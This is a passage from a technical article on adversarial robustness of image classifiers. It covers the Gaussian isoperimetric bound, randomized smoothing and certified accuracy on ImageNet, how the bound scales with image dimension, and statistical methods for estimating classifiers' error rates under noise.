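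The base classifier makes a mistake 0.001 from the clean picture. If the direction is overall brightness, a change of this size alters each value of a CIFAR-10 picture by less than 1/200 of a step on the 256-level scale. The smoothed classifier still has a certified radius of 0.233. In fact, it makes no errors, because even a point in the middle of the sheet has only about 1% of its noisy copies inside the sheet.

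Half of the noisy copies are within about 0.066 of the sheet, so they are vulnerable in the way the isoperimetric theorem requires. But copies on opposite sides of the sheet have to move in opposite directions to reach it, so no single change applied to all the copies turns more than about 1% of them into errors.

The next table compares this sheet with the three error sets from the previous section. All four have μ = 0.01, and distances are in units of σ. The picture has 3,072 dimensions.

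| Error set of the base classifier | Base classifier, median from noisy copies | Base classifier, from the clean input | Smoothed classifier, from the clean input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half-space | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Two parallel half-spaces | 1.90 | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| Everything outside a centred ball | 1.65 | 57.07 | 13.6 |
| A thin sheet beside x₀ | 0.66 | 0.01 | no errors |

The entries in the first column of distances are all at most 2.33, and those in the last column are all at least 2.33. The column between them has values both above and below 2.33, because neither theorem bounds the distance from the clean input to the base classifier's errors.

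Smoothing can also bring errors closer. When the error set is the outside of the ball, smoothing reduces the distance to the nearest error from 57.07σ to about 13.6σ, because a move of that length already pushes half of the noisy copies out of the ball. The certified radius is 2.33σ, much less than the true distance.

More information about the base classifier can narrow such gaps. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also measures the error rate under a second kind of noise, for example Gaussian noise without its longest vectors. A classifier that errs only outside the ball makes no mistakes under this second noise. Errors filling a half-space would cause some, so the extra measurement rules out that worst case in the Neyman–Pearson argument, and the certified radius can grow.

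### Voting in practice

The theorem applies to a vote over all possible noise, but a working system can only use a finite number of noisy copies. The prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues therefore gives no answer when the leading label is not clearly ahead. With 100 copies of each ImageNet picture at σ = 0.25, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the procedure gave no answer for 12% of the pictures. With 10,000 copies, that fell to 1%.

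An attacker who changes the input by slightly less than the certified radius cannot make the full vote wrong, but may bring it close to a tie, and the system will then often decline to answer.

Certifying a radius requires many more copies than making a prediction, because the procedure has to show that μ is small, with a confidence interval to allow for chance. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 pictures in the standard ImageNet evaluation set with that many copies of each would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

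### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Researchers compare smoothed classifiers by their certified accuracy at a radius r, which is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, with σ = 0.25. A change of length 0.5 can shift one colour value by half its range. At the time, no other method could certify full-size ImageNet classifiers.

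Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test pictures whose error rate under noise is low enough to guarantee that radius. At σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.5 is 2σ, so μ must be below Φ(−2), or 2.3%. The 2019 classifier met this condition for about half of the test pictures. At σ = 0.5, μ only has to be below 15.9%, but the noise also hides more of the picture. With no required radius, the classifier's accuracy was 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.

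An ordinary network is a poor base classifier because it was not trained on noisy pictures, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on pictures with Gaussian noise. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced the alternative of placing a noise-removing network in front of an ordinary classifier. The same guarantee applies, with the two networks together as the base classifier. However, the early noise removers were not good enough, and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was only 33%.

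The large improvement came from diffusion models, image generators that learn to remove Gaussian noise from pictures. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) put a publicly available diffusion model in front of a classifier that labels 88.6% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly. Without retraining either network, they raised the best certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 57% to 71.1%. They removed the noise in a single step. The usual many-step process produces sharper pictures, but it made the classifier less accurate, probably because each extra step adds fresh noise, which destroys information about the original.

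Comparing the two methods at σ = 0.5 shows the change in error rates directly. At this noise level, a radius of 1.0 again requires μ to be below 2.3%. The 2019 classifier met this condition for 37% of pictures, and the diffusion method met it for 52.4% in tests by Sun and colleagues.

Two later improvements also lowered the noise error rate. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025), Lei, Berner and colleagues trained a single network to form similar internal representations of a picture at neighbouring noise levels, and then to classify noisy pictures directly, so no separate diffusion model is needed. One version certified a picture in 6 seconds with 10,000 noisy copies, compared with almost four minutes for the diffusion method.

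In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) kept the diffusion model and addressed the effect of its errors on the classifier. When the model estimates the noise incorrectly, the cleaned image differs from the original in ways that can mislead the classifier. They searched for noise that led to especially damaging errors and trained the classifier on the resulting images.

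| Work | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 40% |
| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |

The figures from Hedayatnia and colleagues are the highest in every column, but they come from only 100 test pictures. A percentage from a sample that small has a standard error of four to five points, so their lead over the 71.1% that Carlini and colleagues measured on 1,000 pictures could be chance. The ten-point lead at radius 1.0 is harder to attribute to chance.

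The last row of the table is not quite comparable with the others. It reports a single system, from Sun and colleagues, that chooses the noise level for each picture, while the other rows use whichever noise level works best at each radius. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the diffusion method with σ fixed at 0.5 did slightly better than their system at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, but certified nothing at 2.0.

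*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) compares its new method with earlier ones on ImageNet. Diffusion-based smoothing still certified more images, but the new method was 9 to 12 times faster than the best diffusion systems.

Another approach is to build a network whose output cannot change faster than its input, which requires no noise. A single evaluation then gives the certified radius, with no sampling error. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, extended this to networks with two billion parameters and certified 22.4% of ImageNet pictures at radius 1.0, well below the 37% that smoothing achieved in 2019. Restricting the network's layers also lowers ordinary accuracy, which was 41.0% for the same network. Smoothing gets its Lipschitz property from the noise, so the base classifier can be any network that makes few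 errors on noisy pictures.

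## How the bound behaves as the dimension grows

The dimension n does not appear in the isoperimetric bound −σΦ⁻¹(μ), yet many researchers regard adversarial examples as a high-dimensional problem. Whether the bound stays the same, shrinks or grows with n depends on what is held fixed: the noise level σ, the total length of the noise, or the content of the picture.

### The same noise per pixel, or the same total noise

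The table shows both of the first two choices for an error rate of 1%.

| Dimension n | Noise length if σ = 0.1 | Cap if σ = 0.1 | σ if noise length is 5.54 | Cap if noise length is 5.54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.233 | 3.2 | 7.44 |
| 3,072 | 5.54 | 0.233 | 0.1 | 0.233 |
| 150,528 | 38.8 | 0.233 | 0.0143 | 0.033 |

At a fixed noise level, the cap stays at 0.233 as the dimension grows, but the noise gets longer. In three dimensions, a typical noise vector is shorter than the cap, so a linear classifier with this error rate errs only when the noise is unusually long. Ford and colleagues point out that for a CIFAR-10 image, the noise is more than 20 times longer than the distance to the nearest error. For an ImageNet image, it is 167 times longer.

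If the total length of the noise stays at 5.54 instead, σ must shrink in proportion to 1/√n, and the cap shrinks with it. An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, so its cap is one seventh as large, or 0.033. But the ImageNet classifier is also more fragile, because it errs on 1% of noisy copies even though the noise, at σ = 0.0143, typically changes each value by less than four steps out of 256.

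Both choices give the same ratio of noise length to cap, because σ cancels:

σ√n / (−σΦ⁻¹(μ)) = √n / (−Φ⁻¹(μ)).

This ratio is about 126 for the noisy panda picture at an error rate of 0.1%. The factor of √n therefore accounts for most of the 160-fold gap that Ford and colleagues found.

### Why so little of the noise points towards the boundary

Nearly all noisy copies lie close to a sphere of radius σ√n around the clean input. A linear classifier's boundary cuts a cap off this sphere, and the noise error rate is roughly the cap's share of the surface. The distance from the clean input to the nearest error is the distance from the sphere's centre to the boundary.

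Take a sphere of radius 1, with its north pole in the direction of the boundary. The area at height t above the equator is proportional to

(1 − t²)^((n − 3)/2).

In 3,072 dimensions the exponent is 1,534.5. The area at height 0.05 is 2% of the area at the equator, and 99.4% of the surface lies between heights −0.05 and 0.05. A plane that cuts off 1% of the surface must therefore pass very close to the centre.

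| Dimension n | Height of a plane that cuts off 1% of the sphere |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.23 |
| 3,072 | 0.042 |
| 150,528 | 0.0060 |

For CIFAR-10 noise of length 5.54, a height of 0.042 corresponds to a distance of 0.233, as before.

The choice of north pole makes no difference, so a random noise vector is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance. When a noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image only just reaches the boundary, its noise has a squared length of about 30.7, and the component towards the boundary contributes 0.054 of that, or less than 0.2%. An attacker can keep that component and drop the rest.

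### Distances along random directions

The same geometry explains why Fawzi and colleagues found errors in random directions to be about √n times as far away as the nearest error. If the nearest error is at distance d from the clean input, a line through the clean input in a random direction v of length 1 meets a linear classifier's boundary at distance

d / |w·v|.

The component w·v is typically about 1/√n in size. When n is large, half of all random lines meet the boundary within a distance of 1.48√n·d, counting both directions along the line. For a CIFAR-10 picture with d = 0.233, that distance is about 19. This agrees with the 1% error rate at a noise length of 5.54, because only a few random directions point closely enough toward the boundary to reach it within that length.

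The paper's theorem is less precise. For a two-class linear classifier, it guarantees that the distance is between 0.31 and 33 times √n·d with at least 90% probability. The version for curved boundaries also needs the curvature condition described earlier. Fawzi and colleagues call the result a "blessing of dimensionality", because a classifier can withstand a lot of random noise even when an error is very near.

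An attacker can benefit without controlling all n dimensions. If the attacker can search freely within a random subspace of m dimensions, the factor falls from √n to √(n/m). For an ImageNet picture, ten random directions reduce it from 388 to 123. One demonstration allowed only mixtures of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", moved and resized at random. These mixtures spanned 1/228 of the picture's dimensions, so the formula gives a factor of about 15. The best mixture was invisible to the eye and made a network label the picture a pineapple.

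### Two concentric spheres

The 1/√n decline also appears in an artificial task without added noise. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell whether a random point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or a concentric sphere of radius 1.3. They described the work in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also titled *Adversarial Spheres*.

They proved that if a classifier gets a fraction p of the inner sphere right, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of order

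Φ⁻¹(p)/√n.

Since p = 1 − μ, this is the isoperimetric bound with σ = 1/√n, which makes the typical noise length 1. The sphere's radius corresponds to the noise length and stays fixed as n grows. The proof again uses the fact that, among sets of equal size on a sphere, caps have the smallest neighbourhoods. In high dimensions, even a small cap extends almost to the equator. With an error rate of 1%, the average distance is at most about 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.042 in 3,072.

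One network, trained on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, made no mistakes on 20 million test points. But a search along the inner sphere found errors an average of 0.18 from random points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. An error rate of one in ten million would cap the average distance at about 0.23, so errors too rare to show up in testing can still be close to almost every point.

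The researchers repeated the training in fewer dimensions, and the search found no errors below 100 dimensions. At 100 dimensions the average distance was about 0.7, almost four times the distance at 500. The factor 1/√n accounts for a ratio of only 2.2, so the network probably also made more errors on the harder 500-dimensional task.

Gilmer and colleagues also trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data. Whenever a network made enough errors to measure, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum for its error rate. A network with eight layers and 29 million parameters followed the same curve as a much simpler one whose decision boundary can only be an ellipsoid.

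However, a classifier can be free of errors even in high dimension. When trained on 50 million points, the ellipsoid network learned a boundary that separates the spheres perfectly, so it has no adversarial examples. When trained on one million, it made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but its ellipsoid crossed the spheres along more than half of its 500 axes.

The sphere theorem does not hold for MNIST, because real images are not spread evenly in all directions as points on a sphere are. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a half-space that contains 1% of MNIST digits and is 6.59 away from the average digit, by placing it in the direction where the digits vary most. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors much closer, at an average distance of 1.3.

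### Sharper pictures of the same thing

Real images gain dimensions mostly through higher resolution. In the simplest case, we replace each pixel with a b×b block of identical pixels, which multiplies the dimension n by b² without changing what the image shows.

A classifier for the small pictures can handle the large ones if it averages each block first. The average of b² independent noise values has a standard deviation b times smaller than theirs. Noise of level bσ on the large picture therefore has the same effect as noise of level σ on the small one and causes the same error rate μ. The isoperimetric cap for the large picture is

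−bσΦ⁻¹(μ),

which is b times the original.

The actual adversarial distances grow by the same factor. The shortest change that shifts a block's average by some amount adds that amount to each of the block's b² pixels, so a change of length r to the small picture becomes a change of length br to the large one. The picture's length as a vector also grows by a factor of b, as does the distance between an all-black and an all-white picture.

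With b = 7, a CIFAR-10 picture reaches the usual ImageNet size. The next table compares the ways of reaching that size, all at an error rate of 1%.

| | σ | Noise length | Cap | Cap as a share of the black-to-white distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 size | 0.1 | 5.54 | 0.233 | 0.42% |
| ImageNet size, same noise level | 0.1 | 38.8 | 0.233 | 0.06% |
| ImageNet size, same noise length | 0.0143 | 5.54 | 0.033 | 0.009% |
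| ImageNet size, same content | 0.7 | 272 | 1.63 | 0.42% |

If a linear classifier averages the blocks and the noise stays at σ = 0.1, its error rate drops from 1% to around 10⁻⁵⁹. A classifier that still misclassifies 1% of noisy copies at that noise level has gained nothing from the extra pixels, so its cap is small compared with the size of the picture.

Cohen and colleagues used the averaging argument to address a concern about randomized smoothing. The certified radius does not grow with n on its own, so a fixed radius looks less impressive for a larger image. They proved that averaging 2×2 blocks allows twice the noise and doubles the certified radius. In their illustration, a hummingbird in a photograph with noise of σ = 0.5 is easy to recognize at 224×224 pixels but not at 56×56.

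Their certified accuracies are consistent with some gain from larger pictures, though much less than the averaging argument allows. At a radius of 1.0, they certified 37% of ImageNet pictures and 22% of CIFAR-10 pictures, even though ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has only ten. With a full sevenfold gain, a radius of 3.5 on ImageNet would be comparable to 0.5 on CIFAR-10, where they certified 43%, but they certified only 12% on ImageNet even at the smaller radius of 3.0. ImageNet's larger number of classes may explain part of the shortfall.

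### Measurements at four resolutions

To isolate the effect of resolution, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same photographs to four sizes: 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. They considered an earlier experiment with duplicated MNIST pixels inconclusive because the digits were so simple. Their study used three collections:

- VegSeed, 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed;
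- Food-30, 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes;
- ResynthDB, 17,411 artificial pictures, which the network must sort by which of ten image generators produced them.

For each collection and size, they trained four kinds of network: MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50 and a classifier built on CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned pictures. Each came in four versions. One had no defence, one had adversarial training, and two cleaned the picture before classifying it, one by JPEG compression and the other with a noise-removing network. This made 192 networks, each trained and tested at a single size.

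For each picture that a network had classified correctly, the researchers then searched for the smallest change that would make the network mislabel it. They measured a change by its mean squared size per pixel value and reported the level that was enough to make the network mislabel 90% of these pictures. This level fell in all three collections as the pictures got larger, and the researchers call this a "curse of dimensionality".

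The isoperimetric bound applies to total ℓ2 distance, which is √(n × mean squared change). The table gives both measures for the most robust network at each size.

| Collection | Measure | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | mean squared change | 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.36 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ |
| | ℓ2 distance | 2.86 | 2.22 | 3.80 | 4.55 |
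| Food-30 | mean squared change | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.49 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.65 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ |
| | ℓ2 distance | 1.97 | 2.71 | 4.12 | 5.22 |
| ResynthDB | mean squared change | 7.11 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.75 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.48 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.08 × 10⁻⁶ |
| | ℓ2 distance | 0.93 | 1.36 | 1.13 | 1.22 |

From 64 to 400 pixels, the ℓ2 distance grows by a factor of 2.6 for Food-30, 1.6 for VegSeed and 1.3 for ResynthDB. The distance for VegSeed dips at 128 pixels because the most robust network changes from EfficientNet at 64 pixels to ResNet-50 at the larger sizes. The distance for ResNet-50 alone rises steadily from 1.72 to 4.55.

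Over the same range, the ℓ2 norm of the pictures grows 6.25-fold. If the networks used the extra pixels as well as block averaging does, the ℓ2 distance would grow by the same factor and the mean squared change would stay the same. If the ℓ2 distance stayed constant, the mean squared change would fall by a factor of 39. It actually falls by factors of 5.6 to 23. An attacker therefore needs a less visible change to fool a network on larger pictures, although the ℓ2 norm of that change is somewhat larger.

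The pattern is clearest for Food-30, where the ℓ2 distance grew for all 16 combinations of network and defence. For ResynthDB, the distance grew for every version of EfficientNet and the CLIP classifier, but shrank or stayed the same for every version of MobileNet and ResNet-50. For the adversarially trained MobileNet, it fell from 0.93 to 0.32.

All these distances are upper estimates, because the search may miss the nearest error. The study measured changes to clean images and did not report error rates under Gaussian noise, so it does not test the isoperimetric bound.

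### Is the dimension to blame?

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether high-dimensional geometry, the distribution of real pictures or the design of neural networks causes the trend. The averaging argument rules out part of the first explanation. Suppose we apply the most robust 64-pixel network for Food-30 to 256-pixel pictures by averaging 4×4 blocks. The distance needed to fool it on 90% of pictures would be about 4 × 1.97 = 7.9, compared with 4.12 for the best network trained on 256-pixel pictures. The figure is approximate because the study shrank its pictures by interpolation instead of exact block averaging. A larger n therefore did not force the robustness per pixel to fall.

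Using smaller pictures would reduce accuracy, since the networks for small pictures usually classified fewer unaltered pictures correctly. A network that uses fine detail to gain accuracy also becomes sensitive to changes in that detail. This may be why ResynthDB shows the steepest fall in mean squared change. The traces that distinguish one image generator from another are probably faint and fine, and averaging would erase them.

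The study also tested targeted attacks, which must produce a particular wrong label. At 64 pixels, these needed 3.5 to 3.8 times the mean squared change of an attack that accepts any wrong label, or just under twice the ℓ2 distance. At 400 pixels, the ratio of mean squared changes fell to 2.3 for VegSeed and 2.6 for Food-30, but for ResynthDB it was 3.9, slightly higher than at 64 pixels. The isoperimetric bound applies equally to the set of points with one particular wrong label, so it also gives a modestly higher cap on distance for targeted attacks. If a classifier gives some wrong label to 1% of noisy copies and a particular one to 0.1%, the cap at σ = 0.1 rises from 0.233 to 0.309, whatever the dimension.

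In the same study, the researchers also measured how much of the space the pictures occupy. For each class, they drew the smallest box around its pictures, with sides along the directions in which the pictures vary independently, and wrote the box's volume as exp(−λn). The volume would shrink exponentially as n grows if λ stayed the same, but λ increased, so the volume shrank even faster. For VegSeed, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels a side to 2.91 at 96 pixels, and the geometric mean of the box's side lengths fell from 0.45 to 0.054. The boxes for the other two collections shrank in the same way.

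These estimates require more pictures than dimensions, so the researchers had to stop at 96 pixels and create at least 30,000 altered versions of the photographs in each class by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering them. The exact values of λ depend on those alterations, but the trend is expected because neighbouring pixels in a sharp photograph are nearly alike, so most of the added directions contain little variation.

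Such small volumes undermine theorems that derive adversarial examples by assuming that each class is spread widely over the space. They do not affect the Gaussian bound, because the noise around a picture spreads equally in all directions even if real pictures do not.

Salvatore and colleagues measured the dimension of the regions that networks assign to each class. They sampled points that a network labels with at least 90% confidence and counted the directions in which the points vary substantially. For a standard CIFAR-10 network the count was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. For a standard ImageNet network it was over 130,000 out of 150,528. A region that extends in nearly every direction is likely to pass close to any given picture, including pictures of other classes. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions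 were more robust, and their regions were farther from random static. Even the most robust networks had regions of about 250 dimensions. This correlation does not establish that reducing the dimension would make a network robust.

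## Estimating the bound for an actual network

Applying the isoperimetric bound to a trained network requires μ, the network's error rate on noisy copies of a particular image. Nobody can calculate μ exactly for a large network, so researchers usually estimate it by running the network on many noisy copies and measuring the fraction it misclassifies. This takes only the network's predictions, not its weights or gradients.

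### From a count of errors to a cap

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a noise level σ and a clean input x₀ that the network labels correctly.
2. Draw N noisy copies of x₀ and count the number k that the network mislabels.
3. Calculate a lower confidence limit for μ from k and N.
4. Insert this limit for μ into −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Suppose that σ = 0.1 and the network mislabels 10 of 1,000 noisy copies. Estimating μ as 0.01 gives a cap of 0.233 on the median adversarial distance of the noisy copies. But a network with a true error rate of 0.007 could easily make 10 errors in 1,000 by chance, and its true cap would be higher than 0.233. A safe cap must therefore be calculated from a value that μ is unlikely to be below.

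Clopper and Pearson published the standard way of finding such a value in 1934. Their lower limit is the error rate at which k or more errors would occur with only a small probability α. It solves

P[at least k errors in N draws, if the error rate is μ] = α.

For 10 errors in 1,000 draws and α = 0.05, the solution is 0.0054. Since Φ⁻¹(0.0054) is about −2.55, the median distance is at most about 0.255, with 95% confidence. Whatever the true error rate, at least 95% of repetitions of the procedure would give a valid upper bound.

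The next table keeps the observed error rate at 1% and varies the number of draws.

| Errors | Draws | 95% lower limit for μ | Cap for σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0005 | 0.328 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.0054 | 0.255 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.0084 | 0.239 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.0095 | 0.235 |

Sampling error affects the cap much less than it affects the estimated error rate. With 10 errors in 1,000 draws, the standard error of μ is 31% of the estimate, but the standard error of the cap is only 5% of its value, because Φ⁻¹ changes slowly. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, found that for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, estimates of the error rate took around 10,000 draws per image to settle.

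Certification by randomized smoothing uses the upper end of the confidence interval instead, because it requires μ to be small. The same 10 errors give an upper limit of 0.0169 for μ, which certifies the majority vote up to a distance of 0.212.

The 95% confidence level applies to each picture separately, so in a test of 10,000 pictures, up to about 500 caps could be too low by chance. A researcher who wants all the caps to hold at once needs a much smaller α.

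### When no copy is an error

If the network labels all the noisy copies correctly, the lower limit for μ is zero and the theorem gives no upper bound on the distance to the nearest error. A classifier with no errors anywhere would always produce this result, so the sample cannot rule one out.

Zero errors in 1,000 draws imply, with 95% confidence, that μ is at most 0.003. An error rate of 0.003 gives a cap of 0.275, but the true error rate may be far lower and the true cap therefore far higher, so it would be a mistake to report 0.275 as the cap.

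Drawing more copies helps only if errors are not too rare. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, you need about 3/μ draws, or three million when μ is one in a million. At the speed Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019, that would take almost an hour for one ImageNet picture. Researchers sometimes draw samples of similar size for small networks. For example, *SCARCE* (2026) used a million randomly altered versions of each MNIST picture to check a faster method.

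Another option is to increase the noise until errors appear. For each picture, Ford and colleagues looked for the noise level σ at which the error rate was 1%, which makes the cap 2.33σ. The cap applies to copies with that amount of noise, so if a picture tolerates more noise, its cap applies to noisier copies. If the search for σ uses random samples, the final error count should come from new samples, because choosing σ based on the same samples could bias the count.

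### Estimating very small error rates

Rare-event sampling breaks one very unlikely event into several fairly likely ones. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applies one such method, multi-level splitting, to neural networks. For each noisy copy of the input, the method takes the network's highest score for any wrong label and subtracts its score for the correct one. The copy counts as an error if the difference is zero or more.

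The method starts with ordinary noisy copies and keeps the tenth with the highest scores. It duplicates these to restore the original number, then moves each duplicate at random, rejecting any move that takes its score below the lowest score among the copies kept. Every copy in the new sample is therefore at least that close to being an error, as measured by the network's scores. The method repeats these steps until the lowest score among the copies kept reaches zero. If six rounds each keep a tenth and 30% of the last sample are errors, the estimate of μ is 0.1⁶ × 0.3 = 3 × 10⁻⁷.

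Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Exact methods had shown that the network could violate 172 of 500 safety properties. Splitting found violations of all 172, while ten billion plain random draws found none for eight of them. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. These tests used uniform noise, but splitting also works with Gaussian noise.

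Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, used a version that replaces only the lowest-scoring copy at each step. For Gaussian noise, a random move changes the noise vector z to

(z + sz′)/√(1 + s²),

where z′ is fresh noise and s sets the size of the move. The new vector is again standard normal. If the moves mix the copies well enough, the number of replacements before every copy is an error follows a Poisson distribution. Its mean is ln(1/μ) times the number of copies.

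This distribution gives a lower limit on μ for the isoperimetric bound. Suppose a run with 100 copies ends after 1,600 replacements. Then ln(1/μ) is about 16, so μ is about 10⁻⁷, and the cap on adversarial distance for σ = 0.1 is 0.52. The 95% lower limit for μ is 5.7 × 10⁻⁸, which raises the cap only to 0.53. With 50 moves per replacement, the run uses about 80,000 evaluations of the network, while plain sampling would need about ten million to produce one error on average.

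Tit and colleagues used their method to test whether error rates were below a chosen threshold. On ImageNet, with uniform noise and a threshold of 10⁻¹⁵, the method needed an average of 1,000 to 1,500 evaluations per picture. They kept only two copies at a time, which is enough for a yes-or-no test but gives only a very rough estimate of μ.

Splitting gives less reliable confidence limits than Clopper and Pearson's method, because its limits are exact only when each replacement is independent of the copy it came from. Cohen and colleagues decided against using Webb and colleagues' method for certification because it seemed to lack formal guarantees. Splitting can also miss errors entirely if the scores don't lead the search towards them.

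A faster approach is to aim the noise at errors an attack has already found, as Tit and Furon (2024) do in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*. Suppose the error set is a half-space 5σ from the clean input, so μ is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. If we centre the noise on the nearest error instead of the clean input, half of the draws are errors. We then weight each error by the ratio of the original noise density to the shifted one. A thousand draws estimate μ with a standard error of about 8% of its value. If there are errors elsewhere, this estimate will usually be too low, which loosens the cap but leaves it valid. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023) also speeds up the estimate, using the network's gradients.

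### Averaging over a test set

Papers usually report a single error rate under noise for a whole test set. Putting this average into −σΦ⁻¹(μ) gives a number too low to describe the average image.

Suppose that σ = 0.1 and that the network errs on 2% of the noisy copies of each picture in one half of the set, but never errs on copies of the pictures in the other half. The average error rate is 1%, which would give a cap of 0.233. But the cap is 0.205 for each picture in the first half, and the theorem gives no finite cap for those in the second, so the average of the individual caps is infinite.

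If the better half has an error rate of one in a million instead of zero, its cap is 0.475 and the average of the individual caps is 0.340, still well above 0.233.

The error always goes in this direction because −Φ⁻¹(μ) is a convex function for μ below one half. Its second derivative is −Φ⁻¹(μ)/I(μ)², where I is the Gaussian isoperimetric profile, and this is positive when μ < 1/2. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average:

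average of −σΦ⁻¹(μᵢ) ≥ −σΦ⁻¹(average of μᵢ),

where μᵢ is the error rate of picture i. The inequality still holds if some pictures have error rates above one half, as long as we count their caps as zero.

The effect is large in practice because error rates vary so much between pictures. For the CIFAR-10 networks that Ford and colleagues trained on noise, the average error rate was 9.6% at σ = 0.075 and 22.5% at σ = 0.15, so it was presumably between these at σ = 0.1. Inserting that average would give a cap of at most 0.13. But about 60% of the pictures had error rates below one in a thousand at σ = 0.1, so their caps were each above 0.309. The average of the individual caps was therefore at least 0.185, even if the other caps were zero.

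The median avoids this problem. The cap falls steadily as μ rises, so the picture with the median error rate also has the median cap.

### Clipping, rounding and compression

Gaussian noise often pushes pixel values below 0 or above 1, and many programs clip them back to the valid range. After clipping, the noise is no longer Gaussian, but the bound still holds if we treat clipping as part of the classifier.

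Let E′ be the set of points that become errors after clipping. The error rate μ measured on clipped copies is the Gaussian probability of E′, so at least half of the unclipped copies are within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of a point in E′. Clipping two points never moves them farther apart, so at least half of the clipped copies are within the same distance of an error that is also a valid picture. The σ in the formula is the noise level before clipping.

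Clipping can still change μ. On a black background, it removes all the noise that would darken a pixel and keeps the noise that lightens it. Results with and without clipping describe different classifiers, so a report should state whether the noisy images were clipped.

Rounding to the usual 256 levels is less harmless because two nearly equal values can end up a whole step apart. This can increase the distance between two pictures by as much as √n/255, which is 0.217 for CIFAR-10 and 1.52 for ImageNet. A cap of 0.233 for unrounded CIFAR-10 copies therefore guarantees only a cap of 0.450 for rounded ones.

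Rounding also prevents some small changes. On an ImageNet picture, a change of length 0.233 spread evenly over all 150,528 values alters each by only 15% of a step, so rounding would erase it. An attacker could instead change about 3,500 of the values by one full step each. Giving the network the unrounded noisy copies is simpler, if it accepts them.

Compression can have a much larger effect. Ford and colleagues tested a noise-trained network on ImageNet-C, a standard collection of corrupted ImageNet pictures. At the strongest level of Gaussian noise, the network was 57% accurate when they added the noise in memory, but only 10% accurate on the published JPEG files, which look almost the same to a person. An error rate measured on the JPEG files would reflect both noise and compression.

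The noise must also leave the picture recognizable. A network may give every picture of pure static the same label, such as "frog". With enough noise, its error rate would then be near zero on pictures of frogs and near one on all others. Neither rate would measure how well the network recognizes what a picture shows. Looking at some of the noisy copies is a simple check.

### How close networks come to the bound

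Ford and colleagues compared three CIFAR-10 networks and two ImageNet networks with the bound. They took 1,000 noisy copies of each test picture and searched for an error near each copy using 200 steps of projected gradient descent. This method repeatedly changes the picture in the direction that most favours a wrong label, while keeping the total change within a set limit. They then recorded the median distance to the errors they found.

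The median distances were close to the cap for all five networks, including one with adversarial training and two trained on noise. Adversarial training increased the distances on CIFAR-10, but mainly by reducing the error rate under noise, which also raised the cap.

An attack may miss the nearest error, so the distance it finds can be larger than the true distance but never smaller. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) describes how large the overestimate can be for a defence that cleans CIFAR-10 pictures with a diffusion model before classifying them. In the original evaluation, the defence withstood attacks on 70.64% of the pictures, but a better attack reduced this to 46.84%. When researchers held the defence's random choices fixed during the attack, the figure fell to 16.8%.

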